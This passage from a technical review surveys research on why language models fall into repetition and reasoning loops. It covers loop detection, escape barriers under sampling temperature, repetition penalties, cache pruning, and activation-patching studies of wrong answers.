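The repetition neurons in the last layer cannot keep themselves active inside the network either. No higher layer stores keys and values that depend on them, so they can influence the next forward pass only through the token the model writes. If they stay active throughout a loop, each pass must activate them again.

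Neurons and features in the middle layers could have a longer-lasting influence because the layers above them store keys and values. The experiments so far do not show whether this happens. Hiraoka and Inui kept their intervention on while the model continued writing, and Deng and colleagues added the repetition feature at every generation step to produce their training examples, so neither tested whether repetition continues after the intervention stops.

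To test whether repetition features sustain themselves, researchers could give a model 85 copies of a sentence, suppress the features while it reads them, and stop the suppression at copy 86. If the features immediately reached their usual level for that point, the repeated text would be enough to activate them. If they started low and needed several more copies to recover, their own past activity would help keep them high.

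## Why do reasoning models circle back on the same thoughts?

A reasoning model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. It learns in training to check its steps, notice mistakes and start again, and any of these habits can lead it to repeat earlier reasoning. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes Qwen3-32B working on a puzzle about twelve people who each either lie or tell the truth. The model found two solutions that seemed to fit. Because such puzzles usually have only one, it wrote that it must have made a mistake and looked for another approach. It repeated this in slightly different words at first, then began to write the same short passage over and over.

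### Repeating words and retrying a step

Early in that example, the model kept retrying a step it could not complete, in varying words. By the end it was repeating exact tokens, as Gemini did with "I am a disgrace". A model can also restate a fact without attempting anything new. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg et al., 2025) describes a small model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, that kept explaining in different words that a pair of letters goes in alphabetical order.

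A model that is kept from repeating itself exactly may still keep retrying the same problem. Google's Gemma 4 models sometimes fill a long list with a single entry. One of them, asked for the 88 constellations, gave Volans for the last 41 entries. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by permanently altering between two neurons, in the smallest model, and 1,062, in the largest. On prompts and random seeds they had not used to choose the edits, repetition fell from 46 of 384 responses to 12. But when the two larger models could write 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, their failures mostly became endless self-correction in changing words. One wrote thousands of tokens about the title of a single television episode, including "I am looping". The model probably had not learned the title, and an edit that reduces repetition could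 not supply it.

Training against repetition has a similar limit, because a model that stops repeating itself exactly often still fails to make progress. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* describes training a model to prefer a different token at the exact point where a loop begins. In an early version of one small model, this cut loops on hard math and coding prompts from 10.2% to 1.4%. Larger models have the problem too, and *Jais 3* (2026) reports using the method on all six models in a new Arabic-centred family, the largest with 375 billion parameters. When Lazaridis and colleagues applied it to Qwen3.5-4B, exact repetition disappeared from all 181 responses that had contained it, but 113 of them still ran until they hit the token limit.

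### What changes inside the model

To study loops, Duan and colleagues built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems across seven tasks. Three tasks require long calculations, such as finding a square root to hundreds of decimal places. The other four are puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. They tested 20 open models and six commercial services, and counted numerical loops, in which digits recur, separately from statement loops, in which whole sentences recur. The table shows some of their results, with the open models run at a temperature of 0.6.

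| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, reasoning | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, reasoning | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 26.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, no reasoning training | 24.8% | 0.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking mode | 4.4% | 0.3% |

Numerical loops occurred in every kind of model, while statement loops occurred mostly in reasoning models. The figures for numerical loops may include some correct answers, because a response counts as looping if repeated digits fill more than 500 tokens. One sample problem is to compute the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros.

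In the two models that Duan and colleagues examined most closely, uncertainty about the next token fluctuated during normal reasoning and dropped towards zero at the start of a loop. Entropy, the measure of this uncertainty, is 1 bit when two tokens are equally likely and 0.08 bits when one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%.

The hidden states (the activations at each layer) also become more alike from one round of a loop to the next. After many rounds, the activation vectors at the same token, such as a "But" that opens a paragraph, pointed in almost exactly the same direction and had almost the same length in consecutive rounds.

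The repeated text alone could produce this narrowing, although it looks like a system settling into a cycle and Duan and colleagues call the result an attractor. Each new copy changes the context less than the one before, so the activations at matching words should converge even if nothing inside the model sustains them. The tanh map with a weak gain and a constant input settled in the same way. The researchers did not disturb the activations to see whether they returned.

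### Detecting a loop and predicting one

Duan and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier to distinguish looping from normal hidden states in 12 reasoning models, and accuracy ranged from 95% to 100%. This accuracy is not very impressive, because a simple program could recognise an established loop from the text.

Predicting a loop before the words repeat is more useful and much harder. The researchers averaged the last layer's activations over each sentence and used a linear classifier to give the sentence a score x. They then kept a running total

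S(i) = max(0, S(i−1) + x(i) − r)

where r is the average score in responses that do not loop. A brief rise in the score soon fades from the total, while a sustained rise accumulates. The alarm sounds when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences.

Across eight models, this method caught 64–76% of statement loops before exact repetition began, typically about 45 sentences ahead. It also raised false alarms on 24–34% of normal responses. The test sets contained similar numbers of looping and normal responses, and the method's alarms would be less reliable if loops were rarer. For example, if only 10% of responses looped, and a detector caught 76% of them but raised false alarms on 28% of the rest, about three out of four of its alarms would be false.

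The early signal appears before the wording repeats, but it need not reflect a hidden state that changes before the text does. When Duan and colleagues grouped sentences by their activations, the model was already cycling through a fixed set of groups before exact repetition began. These groups included sentences such as "Wait, maybe I misread the problem", so the text was already going in circles, though not yet word for word.

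Duan and colleagues propose that statement loops begin when the model can neither solve the problem nor stop. Words such as "But", "Wait" and "Maybe" become unusually frequent just before repetition, and the model attends more to earlier uses of them. This finding comes from comparing 50 looping responses with 50 others, so the words may not cause the loop. A hard problem could produce both. Numerical loops seem to start differently, when a long calculation fills the recent text with a regular pattern of digits.

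They also use attention to explain why the model stays in the loop. The model attends mostly to the first few tokens and the most recent 128. Once those recent tokens are all copies, it attends mainly to copies, which makes another copy more likely.

### Students that loop more than their teachers

Pipis and colleagues looked for the cause in training instead. They gave nine open reasoning models problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, and sampled 20 responses to each problem at each temperature. They counted a response as looping if the same sequence of 30 words or word fragments appeared at least 20 times, so differently worded attempts at the same step did not count.

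Many small reasoning models are students, trained on text written by a larger teacher, a process called distillation. OpenThinker3's teacher was QwQ-32B. At temperature zero, the loop rates were:

| Family | 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OpenThinker3 students and QwQ-32B teacher | 30% | 10% | 4% |

A student model that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop no more than its teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping to errors in learning. Models also usually loop more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its attempts at hard problems and 13% at easy ones. The two Phi-4 reasoning models instead looped more on easy problems, often because they found the answer and then kept announcing that they were about to present it.

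The effect of size is less clear elsewhere. Duan and colleagues found no significant relation between size and looping across all their models. Within the DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen family, however, the looping rate falls from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 56% at 14 billion and 50% at 32 billion. In the Qwen3 family, it stays near 30% at every size. Larger models seem to loop less in some families, but size is a poor predictor of looping when the models also differ in training.

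Raising the temperature reduced loops in both studies, though not uniformly. On LoopBench, the overall loop rate for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell from 92% at a temperature of 0.1 to 19% at 1.0, while numerical loops in Phi-4-reasoning rose from 20% to 39%. In the AIME tests, looping largely disappeared at high temperatures, but the OpenThinker3 students still wrote much longer responses than their teacher. Random sampling can get a model past a bad step, but the model still assigns too little probability to the good step.

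### Two ways to get stuck on a graph

Individual steps in a real chain of thought are hard to define, so Pipis and colleagues built a task where the steps are explicit. A start node leads to a root, where five paths branch out, and the goal is at the end of one of them. The model reads a list of all the connections, with the labels shuffled each time, and writes a walk from the start to the goal.

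In the first experiment, the training walks moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 at each step and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. Jumping back is easy to learn, and so is following a path once on it. Choosing the right path at the root is hard, because the model has to work out where each one leads. A model that cannot tell the five apart does best, by the standard training objective, to divide the 0.7 evenly:

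probability of each path = 0.7 / 5 = 0.14

probability of jumping back = 0.3

At temperature zero, the model picks the more probable option and returns to the start, although the training walks usually moved forward. With two paths forward, each would get 0.35 and the model would advance. Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion, but it doesn't require any aversion, because uncertainty splits the probability of progress among several options while the probability of going back stays on one.

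A transformer with 85 million parameters, trained on such walks, did loop between the start and the root. It reached the goal in only 5% of cases, while picking a path at random would have reached it in 20%. The loops vanished when shorter paths made the right choice easier to learn.

The second experiment removed this difficulty. Each training walk followed a random path to its end and, if the path was wrong, returned to the root to try again. A model that learned this perfectly would give each path a probability of 0.2 on every visit to the root. The trained model gave some paths slightly more, and it tended to favour the same ones on later visits. At temperature zero, where even a small preference decides every choice, the model took its most-visited path an average of 11.8 times and reached the goal in 44% of cases. At higher temperatures, it succeeded about 99% of the time.

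The favourite might have lasted because the model was copying its earlier choices from the context. The second most probable option provides a check, because the model never takes it at temperature zero. That option stayed the same between consecutive visits 60% of the time, compared with 80% for the top option, so the preferences do not come only from copying past choices. They also do not require a lasting internal state, because the list of connections stays in the context and the model could compute the same slight bias from it at each visit.

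These loops disappeared when the researchers made each path in the training walks less likely after it was tried. After one visit, for instance, a path's probability fell from 0.2 to 0.1, and the probability of each untried path rose to 0.225. The model trained on these walks never revisited a path at temperature zero and always reached the goal. This shows that the training data caused the loops in the graph task. It is weaker evidence about real models, where several causes probably act at once.

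### One looping example in a thousand

Neither mechanism explains why a model becomes more confident as a loop goes on. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this rise in confidence by rerunning the first experiment with 0.1% of the training examples replaced by walks that went back and forth between the start and the root forever. These examples hardly affect the model's first few steps, but they matter once it has started to loop, because its output then looks more and more like one of them.

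A short calculation shows how quickly this can happen. In an ordinary walk, going from the start to the root has a probability of 0.7 and jumping back has a probability of 0.3. In a looping example, both are certain. If a walk has jumped back k times and is at the root again, the odds that it is a looping example are

(1/999) × (1/0.7)^(k+1) × (1/0.3)^k

An ideal predictor would combine the two possibilities as follows.

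| Jumps back so far | Chance that this is a looping example | Chance of another jump back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 30% |
| 2 | 3% | 32% |
| 4 | 42% | 60% |
| 6 | 94% | 96% |
| 8 | 99.7% | 99.8% |

Each jump makes the looping explanation more likely, which makes the next jump more likely. This feedback happens even though the predictor keeps only the written walk between steps.

The trained model behaved similarly. In most walks, its probability of jumping back rose towards 1 as the loop continued. Without the looping examples, the probability stayed roughly constant. In a version of the task at a temperature of 0.2, the model jumped from the root to the start an average of 34 times with the looping examples and 6 times without them. The examples had no such effect on the model trained to avoid paths it had tried, because it had no loop for them to strengthen. Large models could acquire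 the same tendency, since real training data contains some endlessly repetitive text, but Pipis and colleagues did not test this by changing a large model's training data.

### Cause or effect?

A hidden state that appears only during loops could cause them, result from them, or both, and a classifier would detect it equally well in each case. A direct test would add the classifier's direction to a model that is reasoning normally, or remove it from one that is looping, while keeping the text fixed. Duan and colleagues did not run this test. The experiments that amplified repetition features in Qwen models are better evidence that some internal states contribute to loops.

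The weight edits by Lazaridis and colleagues also show that internal components affect looping. In one Gemma model, changing three neurons cut the number of looping responses from 18 of 96 to 2, and none of five random edits of the same size did as well. But the neurons that seemed most important varied greatly from one loop to another, even for the same prompt. Because the edits were permanent, they may have kept the model from entering a loop rather than broken a state that held it in one.

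Duan and colleagues intervened in loops already under way by adding text that told the model to conclude and give its answer. They did this after three repetitions of a statement or 20 of a number pattern. Given up to 4,000 more tokens, the models finished their reasoning in 58–82% of statement loops and 58–80% of numerical ones. The cache still held everything stored during the loop, so those entries were often not enough to keep the model looping. However, the researchers did not try inserting an irrelevant sentence, and a model that finished may still have answered incorrectly.

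*LoopGuard* instead removes the repeated passages from the cache. On long-document tasks designed to cause loops, this reduced the loop rate in two small models from 93.5–100% to 1.3–2.7%. The models evidently needed access to the earlier copies to keep looping, as the attention account predicts. But removing a copy's entries both hides its text from the model and deletes any activation pattern stored with it, so the result does not show whether the loops depended on the text or the pattern.

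Pipis and colleagues cut off an OpenThinker3-1.5B response just before its final loop, then had both OpenThinker3-1.5B and its teacher model continue from there, five times each at temperature zero. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped every time and its teacher never did, so the text alone did not determine whether a model looped.

A second problem gave a different result. The student made an error that implied a digit had to be zero, noticed the contradiction, and then repeated the same reasoning several times. When the teacher took over at the first contradiction, it corrected the mistake and solved the problem in all five runs. When it took over much later, after the student had fallen into another loop, it got stuck in that loop in all five. The teacher had computed all its activations from the student's text, so it could not have inherited an internal state from the student. The student's text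 was enough to trap a stronger model, at least at temperature zero. At a temperature of 0.7, 34 of the teacher's 50 continuations from the same point made progress, compared with 10 of the student's.

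## How hard is it for a model to leave a repetition loop?

At temperature zero, the teacher model got stuck in its student's loop in every run, but at 0.7 it usually escaped, so a little randomness can evidently free a model. Farid's study of language models as dynamical systems includes a way to calculate the probability of such an escape.

### A barrier and a source of noise

Suppose a model is choosing between only two tokens, and the one that continues the loop scores Δ higher than its rival. At temperature T, the model picks the rival with probability

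1 / (1 + e^(Δ/T))

The last column of the table assumes that the gap stays the same at every token.

| Gap Δ | Temperature T | Chance of leaving per token | Tokens until the chance of having left reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.0067 | about 100 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.000045 | about 15,000 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.00034 | about 2,100 |

Physicists use nearly the same formula to describe how a particle escapes from a dip when random thermal motion carries it over the edge. The gap corresponds to the height of the edge, and the sampling temperature corresponds to the strength of the motion. The particle climbs out gradually, whereas a model leaves a loop in one step, by picking an unexpected token.

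A real loop contains many tokens, and the model can leave most easily at the token where the gap is smallest. Farid calls this smallest gap the loop's barrier. While a model stays in a loop, its future text is known, so a single run at temperature zero gives all the scores needed to calculate the chance of escape at any other temperature.

Farid gave 40 short prompts to the smallest GPT-2 and to Pythia-160M and had each model generate 320 tokens at temperature zero. Both models fell into a loop on 37 of the 40. At low temperatures, the chance of escape varied with temperature as the formula predicts, and the barrier inferred from this curve typically differed from the measured gap by 6–7%. The agreement is reassuring but unsurprising, because the formula follows almost directly from how sampling works. The change in the barrier during a loop is more informative.

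### The barrier grows, then levels off

In GPT-2, the median barrier was 0.36 in the second copy of the repeated text, 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. If there were only one rival token and the temperature were 0.5, the chance of leaving at the weakest token would fall from 33% to 0.9% and then to 0.07%. The real chances are higher because there are many rivals, but leaving a loop is clearly much easier early on.

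In most of the loops, the barrier levelled off as the hidden states in successive copies became nearly identical. A model that samples from all its tokens must eventually leave such a loop at any temperature above zero, so the loop is metastable by the definition given at the start. The expected wait grows exponentially as the temperature falls. If the barrier instead rose by a fixed amount with every copy, the model could have a real chance of never leaving, even with unlimited time.

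In practice, the model has to leave before it reaches its length limit. Farid estimates the temperature at which half of all loops would survive another N copies as

T½ ≈ Δ / ln(mN / ln 2)

where Δ is the barrier after it has levelled off and m is the number of equally good exits in each copy. A longer generation gives the model more chances to leave, so a lower temperature is enough. The effect is gradual because N appears inside a logarithm. In GPT-2, the median fell from 0.67 for one copy to 0.40 for 1,024 copies.

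Larger models needed a higher temperature to leave a loop. Farid compared four Pythia models, with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on the same data in the same order. From the smallest model to the largest, the median barrier rose from 3.0 to 4.8, and the temperature needed for 16 copies rose from 0.43 to 0.64. At temperature zero, models of every size looped on 33 to 37 of the 40 prompts, so size made little difference to how often they fell into loops.

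These are all very small models by current standards. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) measured a related quantity in eleven models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, pasting in up to 200 copies of a sentence. The quantity was the log-odds of the repeated token, which is the gap between its log-probability and that of all other tokens combined. After 200 copies, the typical value ranged from 6 in Llama 3.2 3B to 18 in Gemma 2 9B. At 18, the chance of leaving the loop at that token is about one in 66 million at temperature 1. Most of the curves were still rising slowly, so the levelling off may be less complete in larger models.

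Escape is not always harder for larger models, though. In *Word Salad Chopper*, Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models solving math and science problems. They split each chain of thought into passages at its blank lines and looked for passages almost identical in meaning to earlier ones. The table shows how many of the passages after the start of a loop were repeats, as a range across four sets of problems.

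| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 95–99% | 51–97% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 82–98% | 14–77% |

Xie and colleagues conclude that models are unlikely to leave a repetition loop on their own. This fits the results at temperature zero much better than those of the 7B model at temperature 0.6. The larger model may have escaped more easily because its main alternative to repeating was more often a sensible next step.

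### Disturbances inside the layers

Temperature adds randomness only after the last layer has produced its scores. A disturbance inside the network could also free a model from a loop if it grew enough through the later layers to close the gap in score between the two leading tokens.

Farid measured how strongly Pythia's layers stretch small disturbances at different stages of training. In Pythia-70M before training, a typical layer stretched its most sensitive direction about twice as much as it stretched the activations as a whole. By the end of training, it stretched that direction about ten times as much. But across the whole stack, the most sensitive disturbance grew by an average of about 2.4 times per layer before training and only about 3 times after. Each layer had become more sensitive, but to directions that the layer before it did not stretch much. Pythia-160M showed the same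 pattern.

A random disturbance is therefore unlikely to align with the direction that grows most across the whole stack of layers, but one aimed in that direction could still have a large effect. Farid took these measurements on 16-token prompts in two tiny models that were not looping, so they do not show how large a disturbance would break a loop.

### When the sampler closes the exit

Many programs sample only from the most probable tokens. A common method, top-p, keeps just enough of them to reach a set total probability, such as 90%. In the first row of the escape table, the repeated token has a probability of 99.3%. It reaches 90% alone, so top-p discards the rival token and the chance of leaving the loop drops from 0.0067 to zero.

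Chen and Wang call such a loop locked. With top-p at 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the repeated passages they tested, depending on the model, were locked throughout the last ten copies. Without top-p or a similar cut-off, none were. So a sampling setting can determine whether the same network must eventually leave a loop or can never leave it.

The difference matters less in practice than in theory, because a tiny chance of escape is unlikely to free the model within a few thousand tokens. Chen and Wang asked Qwen3-4B for 360 structured outputs, such as tables and JSON data. At a temperature of 0.6, 59 outputs looped until the length limit with the recommended cut-offs, and 53 did without any cut-offs. At a temperature of 1 without cut-offs, 24 did. For Llama 3.1 8B, the counts in the same three settings were 54, 40 and 0.

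### Why more randomness is not enough

Raising the temperature enough prevents nearly all loops but eventually produces nonsense. Farid looked for temperatures that avoid both, counting a text as coherent if it was not much more repetitive than human writing and not much harder for a second language model to predict. For GPT-2, 82% of texts were coherent at a temperature of 0.8, but fewer than 25% were at 0.6 or 0.9. The 410-million and 1-billion-parameter Pythia models had a wider usable range, from about 0.7 to 0.9.

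Farid also ran Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, on 18 school math problems with a limit of 1,024 tokens. It got 5 right at a temperature of 0.2, 11 at the recommended 0.6, and 4 at 1.0. With so few problems, the difference between 0.2 and 0.6 could be due to chance. At 0.2 the model ran out of tokens on 13 problems, but it never repeated itself exactly. It kept returning to the same step in slightly different words, so Farid had no fixed sequence of tokens to calculate a barrier for.

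If loops need high temperatures and ordinary text needs lower ones, a program could try to adjust the temperature as it goes. Farid tested three such controllers on GPT-2:

- The first raised the temperature whenever it detected a loop. Starting from 0.3, it cut the share of texts that ended in a loop from 68% to 6%, but 94% of the texts were still repetitive.
- The second deleted the loop back to its first token, banned that token at that point and tried again at a temperature of 0.5. It eliminated exact loops, but 91% of the texts were still repetitive.
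- The third adjusted the temperature after every token, based on how repetitive and surprising the recent text was. Between 21% and 83% of its texts were coherent, so at best it matched the 82% from a fixed temperature of 0.8.

Farid's explanation is that all three change the noise but leave in the context the repeated text that traps the model. This fits the first controller well. Its brief rise in temperature gets the model past the barrier, but the copies that raised the barrier are still in the context when the temperature drops again. At a fixed temperature of 0.8, by contrast, the model rarely writes those copies in the first place.

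The explanation fits the second controller less well, because that one did delete the copies. Its problem may be that GPT-2 then resumed at a temperature of 0.5, where it tends to write repetitive text even without copies in its context, so it could fall into a loop again.

### Lowering the barrier

Another approach is to lower the barrier directly by subtracting a penalty from the scores of tokens that have already appeared. Chen and Wang show that the result depends on whether the penalty keeps growing. A fixed penalty of 2 reduces a gap of 5 to 3, but once the gap reaches 8, the model is as stuck as it would be at a gap of 6 without the penalty. A penalty that increases with every copy will eventually exceed any barrier that levels off.

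DRY ("don't repeat yourself"), a popular penalty, grows exponentially with the length of the passage the model is copying. To protect formatting, it restarts its count at every line break, colon, quotation mark and asterisk, so it never gets large in text full of these marks. Chen and Wang tested this by inserting colons into repeated sentences. Under DRY, 61% of the locked loops stayed locked when there were six tokens between colons, and 0.2% did when there were eight.

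They then added a penalty based on how many times the same continuation has already occurred, a count that formatting marks do not reset. Across 1,800 structured outputs from five models, 319 looped until the length limit with the recommended settings, 150 with the DRY penalty, one with the new penalty alone, and none with both penalties.

Penalties also suppress useful repetition. DRY lowered accuracy on math problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, probably because a derivation has to reuse its own expressions. The count-based penalty alone did not. When users asked for word-for-word repetition, DRY reduced the success rate from above 90% to about 10%. Lazaridis and colleagues found that a strong penalty led one Gemma 4 model to invent programming commands because it had already used the real ones. The same penalty changed "I cannot help with that" to "I cannot help with thus".

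### Removing the copies

Deleting the repeated text makes a loop easier to leave without penalizing repetition elsewhere. Xie and colleagues trained a classifier to detect loops from the activations at each blank line. When it flagged two passages in a row, they deleted the text from that point, added a new prompt and gave the model a fixed number of tokens to finish. On problems from the 2025 AIME, the 7B model's accuracy was 37.9% without intervention, 29.2% when they only cut off the response, and 37.9% when they let it continue from the new prompt. Some responses looped again afterward.

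*LoopGuard* checks the last 256 tokens for low variety, high compressibility and long runs of near-certain predictions. When it detects a lasting loop, it removes the repeated text from the KV cache but leaves it in the response. The cache keeps the first 32 tokens, a sparse sample of the older context and some recent tokens from outside the repeated blocks.

Whether pruning breaks a loop depends heavily on which entries it removes. In one comparison, all responses looped without pruning, and 79.8% still looped with constant pruning, which intervened 12.5 times per response. The full method intervened 4.8 times per response and left 1.3% looping. Another method, H2O, keeps the tokens that have received the most attention. For Qwen3-1.7B on one task, it raised the loop rate from 93.5% to 99.8%, probably because it keeps the copies of the repeated text, which attract most of the attention during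 a loop.

These tests ran at temperature zero, so randomness could not have freed the model. Removing the copies must therefore have changed the token scores enough for a different token to rank first. But the loop rate can overstate success, because it counts only responses that ran almost to the limit of 2,500 tokens. A response that stopped early with a useless answer would not count. *LoopGuard* did preserve accuracy on a separate set of questions about long documents, scoring 53.6 compared with 50.5 for the full cache.

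### Changing the subject

Inserting new text is less drastic because it leaves the old text in place. Ono Filho (2026), in *Interrupting the Loop*, tested this on base models, which have learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. Each model started from one sentence, such as a line about a baker counting loaves, and had to continue it for 4,500 tokens. Without inserted text, Qwen3-30B-A3B soon got stuck in a loop, in one case repeating "Highly recommended." for two thousand tokens.

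Ono Filho interrupted the model at regular intervals with a short text, which the model treated as its own. Another language model rated how surprising the passages that followed were, from 0 to 10. All the versions in the table also used a mild repetition penalty.

| Interruption every 300 tokens | Surprise |
|---|---|
| None | 1.60 |
| Paragraph break | 1.47 |
| "And so, as before," | 1.08 |
| New subject, earlier text kept | 2.90 |
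| Paragraph break, earlier text removed | 2.07 |
| New subject, earlier text removed | 3.75 |

A pause alone had no measurable effect, so the new subject matters. Removing the earlier text helped further, although the model's context still included its opening sentence.

The ratings understate how strongly the earlier text still influenced the model. Ono Filho rotated through only four interruptions, such as "Meanwhile, in a city with no name,". When one recurred, the model often repeated what it had written after it the previous time. When the interruptions came every 150 or 300 tokens, 65–80% of the passages that followed them were mostly copies of earlier text, about as many as when the model wrote without any interruption or penalty (67%). The interruptions had largely replaced a short loop with a long one, which the rating model often failed to detect because it received only the preceding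 600 tokens. When the earlier text was removed, none of the passages were mostly copies.

In an early trial, the context contained 3,000 tokens of website boilerplate, and the model returned to boilerplate within about twenty tokens of every new subject. It stayed on the new subject only after Ono Filho cleared most of the context.

### What holds the model in place

A loop seems to depend on the model's access to earlier copies of the repeated text, but the prompt and the weights are often enough to start a new loop. *LoopGuard* usually had to intervene several times per response, and GPT-2 stayed repetitive after its loops were gone.

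Removing a cache entry removes both the words and the activations stored with them, but an experiment with *LoopGuard* could separate their effects. Some of the entries it keeps may date from when the model was already looping, and could carry traces of the loop that the remaining words do not. An experimenter could paste the remaining words into a fresh run, so that the model recomputes every entry, and compare how often the model returns to the loop with the kept entries and with the recomputed ones. If it looped less with the recomputed entries, the stored activations would be helping to sustain the loop beyond what the words can explain.

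## Is a wrong answer a state that a model cannot leave?

A model can also get stuck without repeating itself. When the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B completes "The capital of Myanmar is a city called", it sometimes gives the right answer, Naypyidaw, and describes how the city came to be built. More often it writes "Yangon" and describes the wrong city. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) argues that a model that starts on a wrong answer has entered an attractor's basin, which is easy to enter but hard to leave.

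### One prompt, two answers

If right and wrong answers come from different questions, the differences between them could be due to the questions. Akarlar therefore looked for prompts that Qwen sometimes answers correctly and sometimes incorrectly. The model completed each of 61 prompts 20 times at a temperature of 0.7, and a program labelled each completion right, wrong or neither by searching it for listed words. A prompt qualified if at least two completions were right and at least two were wrong. The 27 prompts that qualified included nearly all of those with a false premise, such as "Since the Amazon River flows through Europe," and about a third of those on invented subjects, such as the "Krasnov Effect".

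All runs on a prompt start with identical activations. In 23 of the 25 prompts that Akarlar analysed for timing, the predictions of right and wrong runs diverged immediately after the first generated token. Akarlar calls this an early commitment, but the difference in the first token is enough to explain it. Once one run's context contains "Naypyidaw", for example, and another's contains "Yangon", their predictions should differ whether or not the model has entered a lasting state.

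The activations at the end of the prompt also predicted how often the model would answer incorrectly, with a correlation of 0.78 at layer 15. The correlation disappeared when Akarlar looked only at prompts with false premises or only at prompts about invented subjects. Among the 14 factual prompts it was 0.45, which could be due to chance with so few prompts. The activations seem mostly to have reflected the type of prompt.

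### Swapping activations between runs

To test cause and effect, Akarlar used activation patching, which overwrites some activations in one run with activations saved from another (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). The two runs usually had the same prompt but different outcomes. In each trial, Akarlar replaced the newest token's vector at one of the model's 28 layers, putting the vector from a right run into a wrong run or the reverse, and let the model continue. Each layer had 24 trials in each direction, three for each of eight prompts.

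| Share of trials ending in the target answer | Wrong run, aiming for right | Right run, aiming for wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all layers | 16.0% | 68.5% |
| Best layer | 33.3% (layer 24) | 87.5% (layer 20) |
| 95% interval for the best layer | 18–53% | 69–96% |
| Vector from a right run on another prompt | 12.5% | no test |
| Vector from another wrong run | 12.5% | no test |
| Fresh sample without a swap | 10.4% | not reported |

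The averages are more reliable than the peaks. If every layer had the average success rate and the trials were independent, the best of 28 layers would still match or beat the reported peak more than half the time. This is true in both directions. In another set of trials at layer 20 and the same token, right answers broke only 58% of the time, compared with 87.5% in the first set. But the gap between 16.0% and 68.5% is far too large to be due to chance.

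Akarlar infers that wrong answers lie in a stable basin, where later layers absorb a single correction, while right answers are only metastable. At layer 20, swapping one token's vector corrected 12.5% of wrong runs, and swapping the vectors of four consecutive tokens corrected 33.3%. This seems to support the inference, but the longer swap also gives the model up to four chances to write a word from the right answer, and those words then stay in the text.

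The definition of an attractor requires recovery from a disturbance, and a preliminary test by Akarlar comes closer to checking for this. Akarlar found a direction in activation space associated with wrong answers and removed it during generation. The signal returned within two or three steps, but the model could have recomputed it from the text, which was still there.

### When an answer needs several things at once

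The same asymmetry can arise without a basin if a right answer depends on several parts of the model working together. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls this an AND gate. Breaking any one part changes the output, but restoring one part does not help if another is still broken. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) draws the same distinction between the two directions of patching.

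Suppose a right answer needs three conditions, each of which independently fails half the time. Seven of the eight possible combinations contain at least one failure and give a wrong answer. If an experimenter copies one condition from a wrong run into a right one, the answer breaks in four of the seven cases, because that condition had failed in those four. Copying the same condition from a right run into a wrong one repairs the answer in only one of the seven cases, where it was the only condition that had failed.

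| Conditions copied | Right answer breaks | Wrong answer becomes right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 14% |
| 2 | 86% | 43% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% |

The numbers in this example are invented, so their closeness to the measured averages means little. But the example has a fourfold asymmetry, and larger repairs work better in it, even though nothing in it returns to an earlier state after a disturbance.

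The false-premise prompts make this reading plausible. A wrong answer only has to continue as if the premise were true, while a correct one requires the model to retrieve the fact that the Amazon is not in Europe and also state it. One completion that counted as right began "it is called the Amazon River" and corrected the premise only later. A disturbance at any point before the correction could have prevented it.

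Restoring an output can also be easier than breaking it. In what Chen and colleagues call an OR gate, any one of several parts can produce the output alone, so restoring one part is enough, while breaking one changes nothing. They find that OR gates typically link backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often connect different functions that are all necessary. Whether breaking or restoring is easier may therefore depend on how the parts combine rather than on how stable each answer is.

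### The missing control

All of the controls in Akarlar's experiment concern attempts to correct wrong runs. The paper compares its rates for breaking right answers with the 10.4% baseline, but that baseline is how often a fresh sample is right. The rates should instead be compared with how often a run that started correctly would have gone wrong without a swap. That could be substantial, because 55% of the original completions across the 27 selected prompts were wrong. The rate should be lower for runs that started correctly, but it wasn't measured, so we can't tell how much of the 68.5% the swaps caused.

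The most useful control would be to put vectors from unrelated prompts into runs that reach the right answer. If these broke right answers about as often as vectors from wrong runs on the same prompt, it would mean that right answers are easy to disrupt, and the asymmetry would be little evidence about wrong ones. If only vectors from wrong runs on the same prompt broke right answers, it would be more convincing that a particular wrong state captures the model.

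Showing that a wrong run is in a basin would still require evidence that its activations return after being disturbed. An experimenter could push them in several directions, keep the run's written words fixed, and check whether the activations moved back towards their original path. They would if the run were in a basin, whereas the AND-gate explanation predicts only that the answer would usually stay wrong, perhaps in a different way.

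Akarlar describes the best-layer results as exploratory and recommends at least 100 trials per setting, with the layers chosen in advance. The experiments also cover only one small model.

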